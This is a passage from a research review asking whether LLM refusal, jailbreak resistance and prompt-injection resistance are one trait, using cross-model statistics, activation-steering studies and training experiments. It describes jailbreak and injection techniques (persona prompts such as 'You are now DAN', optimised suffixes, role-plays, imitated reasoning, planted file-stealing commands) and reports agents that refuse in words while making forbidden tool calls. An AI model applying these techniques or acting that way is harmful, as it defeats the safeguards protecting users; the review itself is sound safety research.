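The effect of capability on injection resistance therefore depends on whether the developer has also trained the model to ignore planted instructions, and on whether the scorer counts attacks in which the model tried to follow those instructions but failed.

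### Developers as a common cause

As noted earlier, companies that train separately for all three behaviours could produce correlated scores without any common trait. To see how large a correlation this can produce, split each score into the developer's average and the model's difference from that average. If B is the share of a score's variance that lies between developers, then

r = r_between × √(B_x × B_y) + r_within × √((1 − B_x)(1 − B_y))

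Suppose that half the variance in both refusal and injection resistance lies between developers. Companies that invest in one defence tend to invest in the other, so the developers' averages correlate at 0.60. Among models from the same developer, the two scores are unrelated. The overall correlation is

0.60 × 0.50 + 0 × 0.50 = 0.30

This correlation could be of some use to someone choosing between companies, but not between two models from the same company, because a higher refusal score would not help predict injection resistance there.

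Differences between developers are large enough that they could affect the correlations. Wang and colleagues found that these differences accounted for over half of the variation in jailbreak resistance, even after adjusting for knowledge. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

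Developers also choose where to spend their effort. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested jailbreaks in two areas that developers have worked hard to protect: weapons such as bioweapons, and cyberattacks. Resistance varied substantially between companies and between the two areas. A company that can protect one topic much better than another can presumably also defend against jailbreaks while neglecting injections. Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.1 are consistent with this, since the model handled plain harmful requests slightly worse than recent models but resisted injections better.

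However, the developer does not fully determine how well a model resists attacks. In the 2025 agent competition, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini differed substantially in their resistance despite having similar capabilities.

Comparing models from the same developer is the most direct way to remove the developer's influence. In the 18-model comparison of AgentHarm and InjecAgent, 14 models came from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or Amazon, which each had more than one model. Subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores leaves a correlation of −0.17 between the two benchmarks. Differences between these developers were therefore not masking a strong positive link between refusing harmful tasks and resisting injections, though 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

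A similar check of the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance isn't possible without each model's jailbreak score. Companies that worked on both could still account for much of that correlation.

### How many models are enough?

Small samples leave a wide range of possible correlations. To get an approximate 95% interval, statisticians use Fisher's transformation, which puts the correlation on a scale where its error is roughly normal:

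z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.30, z is 0.31. With 20 models the standard error is 0.24, so the interval runs from −0.17 to 0.78 on the z scale, or from −0.16 to 0.66 when converted back to correlations. With 100 models the correlation interval runs from 0.11 to 0.47.

These intervals assume that the models are independent, and models from one developer usually share training data, methods and safety staff. With m models from each developer, a rough correction is

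effective number of models = n / (1 + (m − 1) × B_x × B_y)

The table applies it to a correlation of 0.30:

| Sample | Effective number of models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent models | 20 | −0.16 to +0.66 |
| 100 independent models | 100 | +0.11 to +0.47 |
| 100 models from 20 developers, with half the variance between developers | 50 | +0.02 to +0.53 |
| 100 models from 20 developers, with each developer's models identical | 20 | −0.16 to +0.66 |

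Wang and colleagues accounted for shared developers in their main comparisons by resampling whole developers. However, they resampled individual models to get the interval of +0.03 to +0.60 for the +0.34 correlation between knowledge and jailbreak resistance, so that interval is probably too narrow.

Desai and colleagues resampled by model family. This is better than treating every model as independent, but a company can release several families that share a safety team. Resampling by developer is therefore safer when the question is about safety training. However, most studies include only eight or nine developers, and resampling so few gives unreliable intervals.

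Resampling by developer gives an interval that shows how much the correlation depends on which companies are in the sample, but it does not remove the developer's influence. If companies that invest in refusal also invest in injection resistance, the correlation will appear in most of the resampled sets. Only comparisons between models from the same company can show whether the link exists apart from that investment.

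Models from new developers add more information than extra models from developers already in the sample. In the example with 100 models from 20 developers, where half the variance is between developers, adding one more model from each developer raises the effective number of models from 50 to about 53. Adding 20 models from four new developers, five from each, raises it to 60.

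## Do the three depend on the same machinery inside the model?

The evidence so far compares models with one another, so it can show whether models that refuse more also resist injections better, but not whether one mechanism inside a model produces both behaviours.

Suppose every model refuses plain and disguised requests through exactly the same mechanism. In the threshold model of refusal, a plain request exceeds the model's refusal threshold by a margin m, and a disguise lowers that margin by s. If m and s vary independently across models, with standard deviations σ_m and σ_s, the correlation between the plain and disguised margins is

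r = σ_m / √(σ_m² + σ_s²)

If models differ three times as much in s as in m, the correlation is only 0.32, despite the shared mechanism. Large differences in s are plausible, since Chang and colleagues found that even models with the same safety training had different weaknesses. As noted earlier, training each behaviour separately can also produce correlated scores without a shared mechanism.

### Directions in activation space

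As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers called an activation, often thousands of numbers long. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some properties of the text seem to correspond to how far the point lies along a particular direction in this space. To find a direction for refusal, researchers average the activations for many harmful requests and for many harmless ones, and subtract:

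r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

The refusal signal is a single number, which measures how far a new activation extends along r. Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a model's activations, but the probe may pick up a signal that the model never uses. To test for a causal effect, they change the activations while the model is running, either removing the signal or adding it. If removing it stops refusals, the model was relying on it. If adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, the signal is enough to produce refusal. Removing a random direction from the activations is a useful control, because a large enough disturbance can change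 any behaviour.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed each model's direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 other harmful requests, but mostly stopped refusing when the team removed the direction. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests; one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

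Even in this study, refusal depended on more than the direction. After a permanent version of the edit, Llama 2 70B gave harmful help on 62.9% of HarmBench requests without its default system prompt (its standing instructions), but only 4.4% with it. The Qwen models showed no such gap.

### What jailbreaks do to the refusal signal

Direct refusal and jailbreak resistance share at least some machinery if jailbreaks work by weakening the signal that produces ordinary refusals. Arditi and colleagues found that one type of jailbreak, a string of optimised text added to the request, suppresses this signal. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports the same for eight jailbreak templates, even though the templates move activations in rather different directions, with an average cosine of about 0.3.

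Strengthening the signal also protects against jailbreaks, some more than others. In *Centered Ablation*, doing so cut the average success rate of four jailbreak templates on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.5%. On Gemma-2-9B, three of the four then succeeded at most 16% of the time, but the fourth, which casts the model as an evil confidant, still succeeded 54% to 69% of the time. The method that blocked the most attacks also caused more refusals of harmless requests than the alternatives.

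*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found that different jailbreaks had somewhat more similar effects inside the model, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. A correction derived from one type of jailbreak also worked against others.

A shared refusal mechanism can give very uneven results across languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful prompts from English into 13 other languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of them in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Yet removing a refusal direction computed from English prompts increased harmful compliance in the other languages too, and directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. The refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages, but the models were often worse at separating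 harmful prompts from harmless ones outside English. A model can therefore have a working refusal mechanism and still fail to refuse because it hasn't recognized that a prompt is harmful.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model can also fail to refuse a request that it has recognised as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) distinguishes a harm signal at the words of the request from a refusal signal at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal, but the harm signal still marked the request as harmful.

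Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied this gap in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They placed harmful requests inside four role-plays, such as a military intelligence exercise, and paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic. Average refusal rates fell from between 41% and 99% on plain requests to between 0% and 10% in the role-plays. To see what had happened inside, the team measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests survived:

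share kept = (δ · r) / (r · r)

Here r is the difference between the average activations for plain harmful and harmless requests, and δ is the same difference inside the role-play. A value of 1 means the role-play has not weakened the difference along r, and 0 means none of it is left.

When a role-play overcame a refusal, late layers kept 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. The models apparently still represented the harm but did not act on it. When the model still refused, the share kept at the start of the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30, but most of the difference was gone there too. The measure therefore separates successful from failed role-plays less sharply than it separates the two positions.

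Editing the activations at the start of the answer restored refusals, and in some settings it did so for every request. This supports a causal role for that step, although the team derived and tested these edits on the same requests. Later edits, tested on separate requests, also restored many refusals. But one of them increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma, so it did not simply repair the model's response to harm.

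Different jailbreaks seem to disrupt different steps. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that DAN, a well-known persona jailbreak, activated the harm signal but suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR's revised requests did the opposite, and an attack that hides the request in code suppressed both. Two models could therefore be equally good at refusing requests they recognise as harmful, but differ in their resistance to PAIR because one is better at recognising harm in reworded requests.

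A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies an attack in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. That text comes after the request, so it cannot alter the harm signal the model has already computed at the request. At full strength, the attack still produced compliance 95% to 100% of the time.

### More than one refusal direction

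Later work also found that a single direction is too simple a description of refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) identified several independent directions that affect it. The number of dimensions refusal occupies may depend partly on how developers trained the model to refuse, according to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026).

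Refusal also has backup mechanisms. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) split the activations of two small models into thousands of simpler features and searched for sets whose removal stopped a refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B they found 110 such features, but 77 of them were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When the team removed only the active features, successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 out of 861 to 372, apparently because some of the inactive features had switched on to compensate. So if a model still refuses after researchers remove one direction, that doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, because a backup may have taken over.

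Some components seem to affect how a model words a refusal. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), Gemma-2-9B normally refused to reveal its system prompt on the grounds that it was confidential. When the researchers strengthened one component of the refusal direction, the model still refused, but on the grounds that sharing the prompt would be harmful. A scorer that searches for refusal phrases could count a change in wording as a change in behaviour.

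### Refusal in agents

Injection attacks often target agents, so it matters whether the refusal mechanism found in chat also controls actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched harmful requests with and without tools, in areas such as finance and healthcare. With tools and an ordinary prompt, each model took an unsafe action on between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat but had the highest rate of unsafe actions.

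The refusal signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe action. But restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe actions in four models. In the fifth, Gemma, it prevented 90%, almost always because the model stopped using the tool. When the models still acted, 80% to 96% of their actions were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether an agent acts more than whether its action is safe.

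This study also reproduced the original single-direction result only in part. Removing the direction lowered chat refusals from 68% to 33% in Command-R, and by less in Mistral and Llama, but raised them in Qwen and Gemma. The results may differ because the teams chose the direction differently. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates and picked one that controlled refusal with little effect on other behaviour, while Gupta and colleagues picked the one with the largest gap between harmful and harmless requests. Only Command-R's direction passed the original check for side effects, so the results for Qwen and Gemma are weak evidence against the earlier finding.

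### Recognising whose instruction it is

Resistance to harmless injections depends on whether the model registers who is speaking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for an internal signal of this. They labelled identical passages of ordinary web text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, then trained a probe on the model's activations. Because only the labels differed, the probe had to learn their effect.

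They then applied the probes to real conversations in four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they relabelled users' messages as tool output, the probes still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role less than 20%. The style of the text affected the signal more than the label did. In a separate test, the team planted the same file-stealing command in web pages and varied the surrounding text. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

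The same weakness can produce jailbreaks. Ye and colleagues attacked six OpenAI models with text that imitated the model's own reasoning. When they put this text in a user's message, about 60% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 0% to 4% for plain requests and standard jailbreaks. When they planted similar text in a web page, the success rate of data theft rose to between 56% and 70%. Rewriting the fake reasoning in a different style while keeping its argument cut the jailbreak's success rate from 61% to 10% and made the text register much less as the model's own reasoning. Some jailbreaks therefore seem to share machinery with injections, although an ordinary role-play jailbreak need not involve confusion about who is speaking.

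These experiments changed the text, not the activations, so something else about the wording could have caused both the confusion and the attack's success. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) changed activations during AgentDojo tasks, along directions computed from runs in which an injection had succeeded or failed. This reduced attack success when they did it at the planted text or just before the agent acted, but had little effect at random positions. The directions that worked for one channel transferred poorly to others, which is evidence against a single internal mechanism for all injections.

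*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) locates obedience to injected instructions in a small set of dimensions late in the model. The location of these dimensions also helps to predict which layer is best for detecting an injection from activations. But detecting an injection this way does not show that the model uses the information. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) trained probes that identified the labelled source of text with at least 97.5% accuracy in four open models. The probes did almost as well before the model had done much processing, so they were probably detecting the formatting. A stricter test found no interpretable evidence that the models represented the source separately from its wording.

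Models can also have a mechanism for choosing between instructions when neither is harmful. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested conflicts between the system prompt and the user over matters such as formatting. Changing Llama-3.1-8B's activations raised its obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53%, though only in four conflicts. Such a result needs a control, because Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that similar interventions made models follow instructions more closely regardless of who gave them.

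None of this proves that injection resistance is separate from refusal. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks, not by tracking where text came from. Leong's results fit this view. Both Claude models he tested ignored a forged order from an administrator to delete files, but often obeyed a casual request from a colleague to do the same. Both messages came from the agent's stored memory, and the system prompt did not forbid deletion. If a model resists an injection because the text looks suspicious, the refusal mechanism could be partly responsible.

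### The missing experiment

The decisive test is to weaken the refusal mechanism and see whether the model becomes more likely to obey *harmless* planted instructions. Harmful ones cannot settle the question. Suppose, in the earlier model of injection attacks, that f (the chance of treating planted text as an instruction) is 30%, r (the chance of then refusing a harmful goal) is 80%, and the agent can complete every task:

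| | Harmful injections that succeed | Harmless injections that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Before weakening refusal | 6% | 30% |
| After removing refusal, if the mechanisms are separate | 30% | 30% |
| After removing refusal, if they are shared | 60%, for example | 60%, for example |

Harmful injections succeed more often in either case, so only harmless ones show whether the agent has become worse at ignoring instructions from the wrong source.

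This experiment also needs the control described earlier, in which the user asks for the same harmless tasks directly, because the intervention may change how readily the agent uses tools. When Gupta and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the share of harmful requests on which Qwen called a tool fell from 59% to 37%, while Command-R's rose from 13.5% to 23%. It would also be useful to run the reverse experiment, changing the signal for who is speaking and checking whether the model still refuses plain harmful requests from its user.

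A search of the literature found no experiment that shows whether weakening refusal makes a model more likely to obey a stranger's harmless instruction. Leong came closest, using harmless file-deletion tasks and changing both refusal and source directions in seven open models. Changing the source directions had no effect in 1,895 trials, but he counted only whether the tool's name appeared in the response, and a model can name a tool while declining to use it. Changing the refusal direction removed refusal phrases in two models, but most of the affected responses still declined or redirected the request.

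A first version of the test would take little work, because "abliterated" copies of open models, with refusal edited out, already exist. Researchers could compare each copy with its original on harmless planted instructions, and on the same tasks requested by the user. If the copy complied with many more harmful requests but followed the planted instructions no more often than the original, that would be good evidence that a model can lose refusal without losing injection resistance. If it followed them more often, researchers would still need to check whether the edit had made it more likely to follow all instructions.

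## Does training for one improve the others?

Researchers can also test for a link by strengthening one behaviour instead of removing it. They might train a model to ignore instructions in emails, then check whether it also refuses more requests for fraud. The result is stronger evidence than a correlation across models, because the model's developer, size and original training data stay the same and so can't explain a change in its scores.

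Extra training of almost any kind can shift safety scores, so a before-and-after comparison needs a control. The best control is a second copy of the model that gets the same amount of unrelated training. Suppose training on injection examples raises a model's refusal rate from 80% to 86%, while unrelated training lowers the second copy's rate from 80% to 76%. The injection examples then made a difference of 10 points, not the 6 points in the before-and-after comparison.

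The other danger is that the model has only learned to refuse more. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) produced that kind of improvement just by making a web agent begin every response with "I can't". The agent refused all the harmful tasks in their test, but its success rate on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

Even with these controls, if training on one set of examples changes two behaviours, that doesn't show that the behaviours share a mechanism, because the examples may have trained each one separately.

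### Training on whose instructions come first

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages, and both over text from tools such as web search. Some training examples contained lower-priority instructions that the model should follow, such as a user's request for an answer in Spanish. In others, the lower-priority text was meant to override the system prompt, and the model mostly learned to answer as if that text were absent. For comparison, they gave another copy of the model similar training without either kind of example.

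The trained model became more resistant to injections, including those that came through tools absent from its training. Its jailbreak resistance also rose by over 30%, although the team says it deliberately excluded jailbreaks from the training data.

The jailbreak result is limited evidence that training for one kind of resistance improves another. The training examples included refusals of persona messages such as "You are now DAN", even when no harmful request followed. In the tests, the team also put the jailbreak text in the system prompt, where it had the highest priority. Learning to rank sources would not by itself make a model ignore the text there.

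More likely, the model had become suspicious of text that looks like an attempt to override its rules. It also refused more harmless requests wrapped in jailbreaks than the comparison copy did, which fits this explanation. The experiment therefore shows some transfer, but not that the transfer came from the model getting better at telling who is speaking.

A newer OpenAI experiment took more care to avoid needless refusals. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5-Mini simple rules that a program could check, such as never revealing a PIN or always answering in a particular format. During training, a second model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rules, then tested and revised them. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward when it followed the rule. The team left out jailbreak tasks because a program cannot grade them reliably. They also added tasks in which a harmless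 request looked forbidden and refusing it counted as a failure.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting injections, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Resisting injections and other conflicts, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Unsafe responses in sensitive conversations | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Following harmless instructions that resemble attacks, TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
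| Graduate-level science questions, GPQA | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The injection result is evidence that resistance transfers from one source of attack to another. In the training examples that Guo and colleagues published, the attack comes in a user's message, while in the internal injection test it comes in a tool's output. But the test's planted goals were harmful, such as sending malicious emails, so better refusal could account for part of the gain. The test also used only fixed attacks.

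The fall in unsafe responses depends on a written safety policy in the system prompt. The policy turns a harmful request into a conflict between the system prompt and the user, which is what the model was trained on. The training did help, because the trained model was safer than the original when both had the policy. But this doesn't show that the model would refuse more without a policy. The team's "jailbreak" test doesn't show this either, because it measures whether users can get a maths tutor to give away an answer.

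Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the tasks that penalised needless refusals. Its average safety score was slightly higher than the full version's (97.4% compared with 95.7%), but its helpfulness score was much lower (61.3% compared with 77.3%). The full version kept most of the safety gain without this loss, so the gain did not come only from refusing more often.

### Training only against injections

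Some defences leave harmful requests out of training altogether. StruQ, an early example, puts outside text in its own labelled part of the model's input and trains the model to treat it as data. SecAlign builds on this by training the model on pairs of answers. In one example, a user asks for a recipe and the outside text contains the word "omelette" followed by a planted question about the origins of yoga. The better answer gives the recipe and the worse one discusses yoga. Training then reduces

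loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before training, σ converts any number to a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The loss falls as training makes the recipe more likely relative to the yoga answer.

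The planted questions are harmless, so the model cannot succeed by recognising harm. This makes the method almost ideal for testing whether injection resistance and refusal are one trait. If learning to ignore questions about yoga also made a model refuse more requests for help with fraud, that would be strong evidence that the two are linked.

Searches turned up no refusal or jailbreak scores for models trained this way. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which presents a successor to SecAlign, explicitly excludes attacks by malicious users from its aims. The team has released its trained models, so other researchers could compare them with the originals on any standard refusal test.

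Chen and colleagues did measure how well the training carries over to agents. The training examples were general questions and instructions, with no agent tasks.

| Model | Injection training | Attack success, InjecAgent | Attack success, AgentDojo | User tasks completed, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 53.8% | 14.7% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign | 0% | 0% | 6.2% |
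| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.5% | 1.9% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 22.9% | 26.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.3% | 2.2% | 87.6% |

The SecAlign version of Llama had the lowest attack success but completed almost none of the user's tasks. Chen and colleagues traced much of this problem to training examples that always put the planted instruction at the end of the outside text. The model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's own request. The new version puts about half of the planted instructions at the start. With the rest of the new method unchanged, this raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%, while attack success there stayed below 2%.

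The Qwen result is the clearest, because attack success fell by about 90% on both benchmarks while the model still completed nearly as many tasks. The same training also lowered attack success for the other models that the team tested on both benchmarks. This is evidence that InjecAgent and AgentDojo measure something in common, which the small correlational studies could not establish. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also reports that training against injections can protect a model in tool settings that were not part of its training.

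The protection has limits, though. When Chen and colleagues let an attacker optimise the planted text against the trained Llama model, 47.1% of attacks in a chat test still succeeded, down from 98.1% before training.

A different kind of test showed that injection training could make a model worse. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gave an agent a tool for sending email and rules about when it could act on a request in a message. When the agent's authority was restricted and the request claimed to come from someone in authority, the original Llama-3.3-70B sent an email 54.0% of the time, and a version with SecAlign training did so 88.2% of the time. One suggested explanation is that the trained model had learned to ignore the typical wording of an attack and did not recognise a polite request as one. The increase could also come from a greater readiness to use tools.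 On AgentDojo, the original Llama's failures included runs in which it made no usable tool call, and Meta-SecAlign training removed many of these.

### Training against jailbreaks

It is unclear whether the benefit also works in reverse, with jailbreak training improving injection resistance. I found no injection scores for models trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, or for models trained to reason over a written safety policy. There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether training against one attack protects against another.

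Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested this mainly on classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and ordinary mail. The main attack, GCG, adds a short string of optimised text to the end of the input to make the model choose the wrong category. In each round of training, the team attacked more examples, added them to a pool and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

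Models of every size also became more resistant to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string differently. But BEAST and GCG both put their strings at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved the GCG string to a point 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model reliably kept its protection.

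These classifiers did not have to refuse anything, so the results are only indirect evidence about chatbots. But the dependence on position resembles the problem with SecAlign, whose training also put every attack in the same place. If training against a string at the end of a message gives little protection against the same kind of string at the beginning, it would be optimistic to assume that jailbreak training protects against instructions injected in a stranger's email.

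### From refusing in chat to refusing as an agent

Refusal training does not reliably carry over even to the same harmful request in a new setting. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, wrote 100 harmful tasks in two versions, one for chat and one for a browser agent. In one task, the chat user asks for an email that persuades someone to share their social security number, while the browser user asks the agent to write that email to a particular address. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent. When people reworded the requests to get past refusals, the agent attempted 98 of the 100.

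The comparison gives the model a browser but also changes the prompt's wording and length, so it doesn't isolate the cause of the drop in refusals. Refusals also drop in other kinds of agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites research that found turning models into coding agents raised the success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of 1.6 on average.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that decline a request in words while making the forbidden tool call. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same mismatch in six of seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They asked each model to use a particular web page for a harmful purpose and recorded whether it fetched the page. Of the responses that fetched it, 33.6% also contained a refusal. A scorer that read only the words would have counted these responses as safe.

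An explicit safety reminder can narrow the gap between refusing in chat and avoiding unsafe actions. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a neutral system prompt with one that stressed safety, the share of requests refused in chat that still led to unsafe actions fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 63% to 39% in Qwen. These models could apply more of what they had learned about refusing than they did by default.

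Nawal and colleagues also ran a training experiment, which the other comparisons lack. They trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples involved a tool. They then tested the models on 296 other harmful requests and checked that the models would still fetch a page to summarise it.

In three models, the training carried over to actions. The share of harmful requests for which the model fetched the page fell from 70% to 51% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 85% to 30% in Hermes-3 and from 90% to 28% in Mistral-Nemo. All three still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of the harmless requests, so they had not just stopped using the tool.

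The other four models gave less clear results. Llama-3.2-3B fetched fewer pages for harmful requests, but its fetch rate for harmless ones also fell, from 100% to 80.7%. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped fetching pages for harmless requests, and Qwen produced repetitive, broken output. Nawal and colleagues used one training recipe and ran it once per model, so they cannot tell whether a gentler recipe would have worked on these four.

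Fewer fetches also do not necessarily mean fewer harmful answers. Before training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly using information already in its weights. The three successes still show that chat refusals and agent refusals can have a common cause. They are not evidence about injection resistance, because the harmful request always came from the user.

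### Does later training damage all three?

If the three behaviours were one trait, training that weakened refusal should also weaken the other two. Researchers have many chances to check this, because developers often train finished models further to specialise them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews evidence that even harmless training data can reduce a model's safety, including a case in which Llama 2 became less safe after training on primary-school maths.

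Hahm and colleagues trained models on ordinary web browsing or coding tasks, with no harmful examples, and tested them before and after. These are four of their eight comparisons:

| Model and training | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% | 2% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% | 3% → 7% |
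| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% | 72% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, coding | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% | 51% → 84% |

In all eight comparisons, the models completed more harmful tasks after training, but loss of refusal does not fully explain the increase. Qwen refused more harmful web tasks after training but also completed four times as many, presumably because it had become better at using websites. The Llama coding agent is stronger evidence of lost refusal because its success on ordinary tasks did not change. Even there, refusals fell by only about 13 points, while completed harmful tasks rose by 23.

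Training can damage some kinds of safety differently from others. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared models trained on several sets of agent data. The models' scores on tests of hazardous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness worsened by similar amounts, but how badly they behaved as agents clearly depended on the training data. One general loss of safety would not produce this pattern. But these tests do not measure jailbreak or injection resistance, and a search found no study that scored both of these and refusal before and after the same training.

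The table below shows the direction of each effect. The direct refusal column includes refusals by agents. Cells are blank where no before-and-after scores were found, though such scores may exist.

| What the training targets | Direct refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Injection resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to trusted instructions | Better with a safety policy in the system prompt | Better, but with more refusals of harmless requests | Better |
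| Ignoring injections | | | Better on standard benchmarks, worse in one test of restricted authority |
| Refusing harmful requests or resisting attacks | Fewer harmful tool calls, clearly so in three of seven models | Better against similar attacks, but dependent on the attack's position (shown in classifiers) | |
| Completing ordinary agent tasks | Usually worse | | |

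## How far can one safety score stand in for another?

A company that has two models' refusal scores may want to guess which one better resists jailbreaks or injections. A short formula converts the correlation between refusal scores and jailbreak or injection scores into the chance of guessing right.

### From a correlation to a choice

Suppose that models' scores on tests x and y follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, so that a scatter plot of the models would form an oval cloud. For two models picked at random, the chance that the one with the better score on x also has the better score on y is

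P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. To see why, let D_x be the first model's lead over the second on test x, and D_y its lead on test y, both scaled to have a variance of 1. Then D_y = r × D_x + √(1 − r²) × E, where E is independent noise. If we plot D_x and E as a point on a plane, every direction from the centre is equally likely. The two leads have opposite signs only when the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). The wedges cover arccos(r)/π of the circle, and the rest is the formula above.

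Here is the formula applied to the three correlations from Wang and colleagues, with the earlier intervals converted in the same way:

| Score the buyer has | Score the buyer wants | Correlation | Chance of picking the better model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful agent tasks | Jailbreak resistance | +0.72 | 76% | 55% to 92% |
| Injection resistance | Jailbreak resistance | +0.21 | 57% | 38% to 73% |
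| Refusing harmful agent tasks | Injection resistance | −0.33 | 39% | 25% to 55% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. These percentages are only illustrations, because the correlations come from about 20 models and have wide ranges. The first two correlations are partial, so they apply to pairs of models with similar general knowledge, which a buyer's two candidates may not have. The formula assumes ordinary correlations and all three are rank correlations, but converting them changes the results by less than a percentage point.

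For the last row, we can count pairs of models instead of using the formula. In the 18-model table of AgentHarm and InjecAgent scores, 148 pairs have no tie on either test. The model that was safer on AgentHarm was also safer on InjecAgent in 58 of them, or 39%. The uncertainty range includes 50%, the rate expected by chance, so this result doesn't mean a buyer should pick the model that refuses less.

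The buyer usually also knows how far apart the two refusal scores are. If one model leads by d standard deviations on test x, its chance of also leading on test y is

Φ(r × d / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.72, a lead of two standard deviations on refusal gives a 93% chance of better jailbreak resistance, but a lead of a quarter of a standard deviation gives only 57%. With a correlation of 0.21, even a lead of two standard deviations gives just 62%. For jailbreaks, then, a refusal score is more useful for ruling out a very permissive model than for choosing between two careful ones, as the paired tests also suggested.

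### Why a good ranking doesn't give an attack success rate

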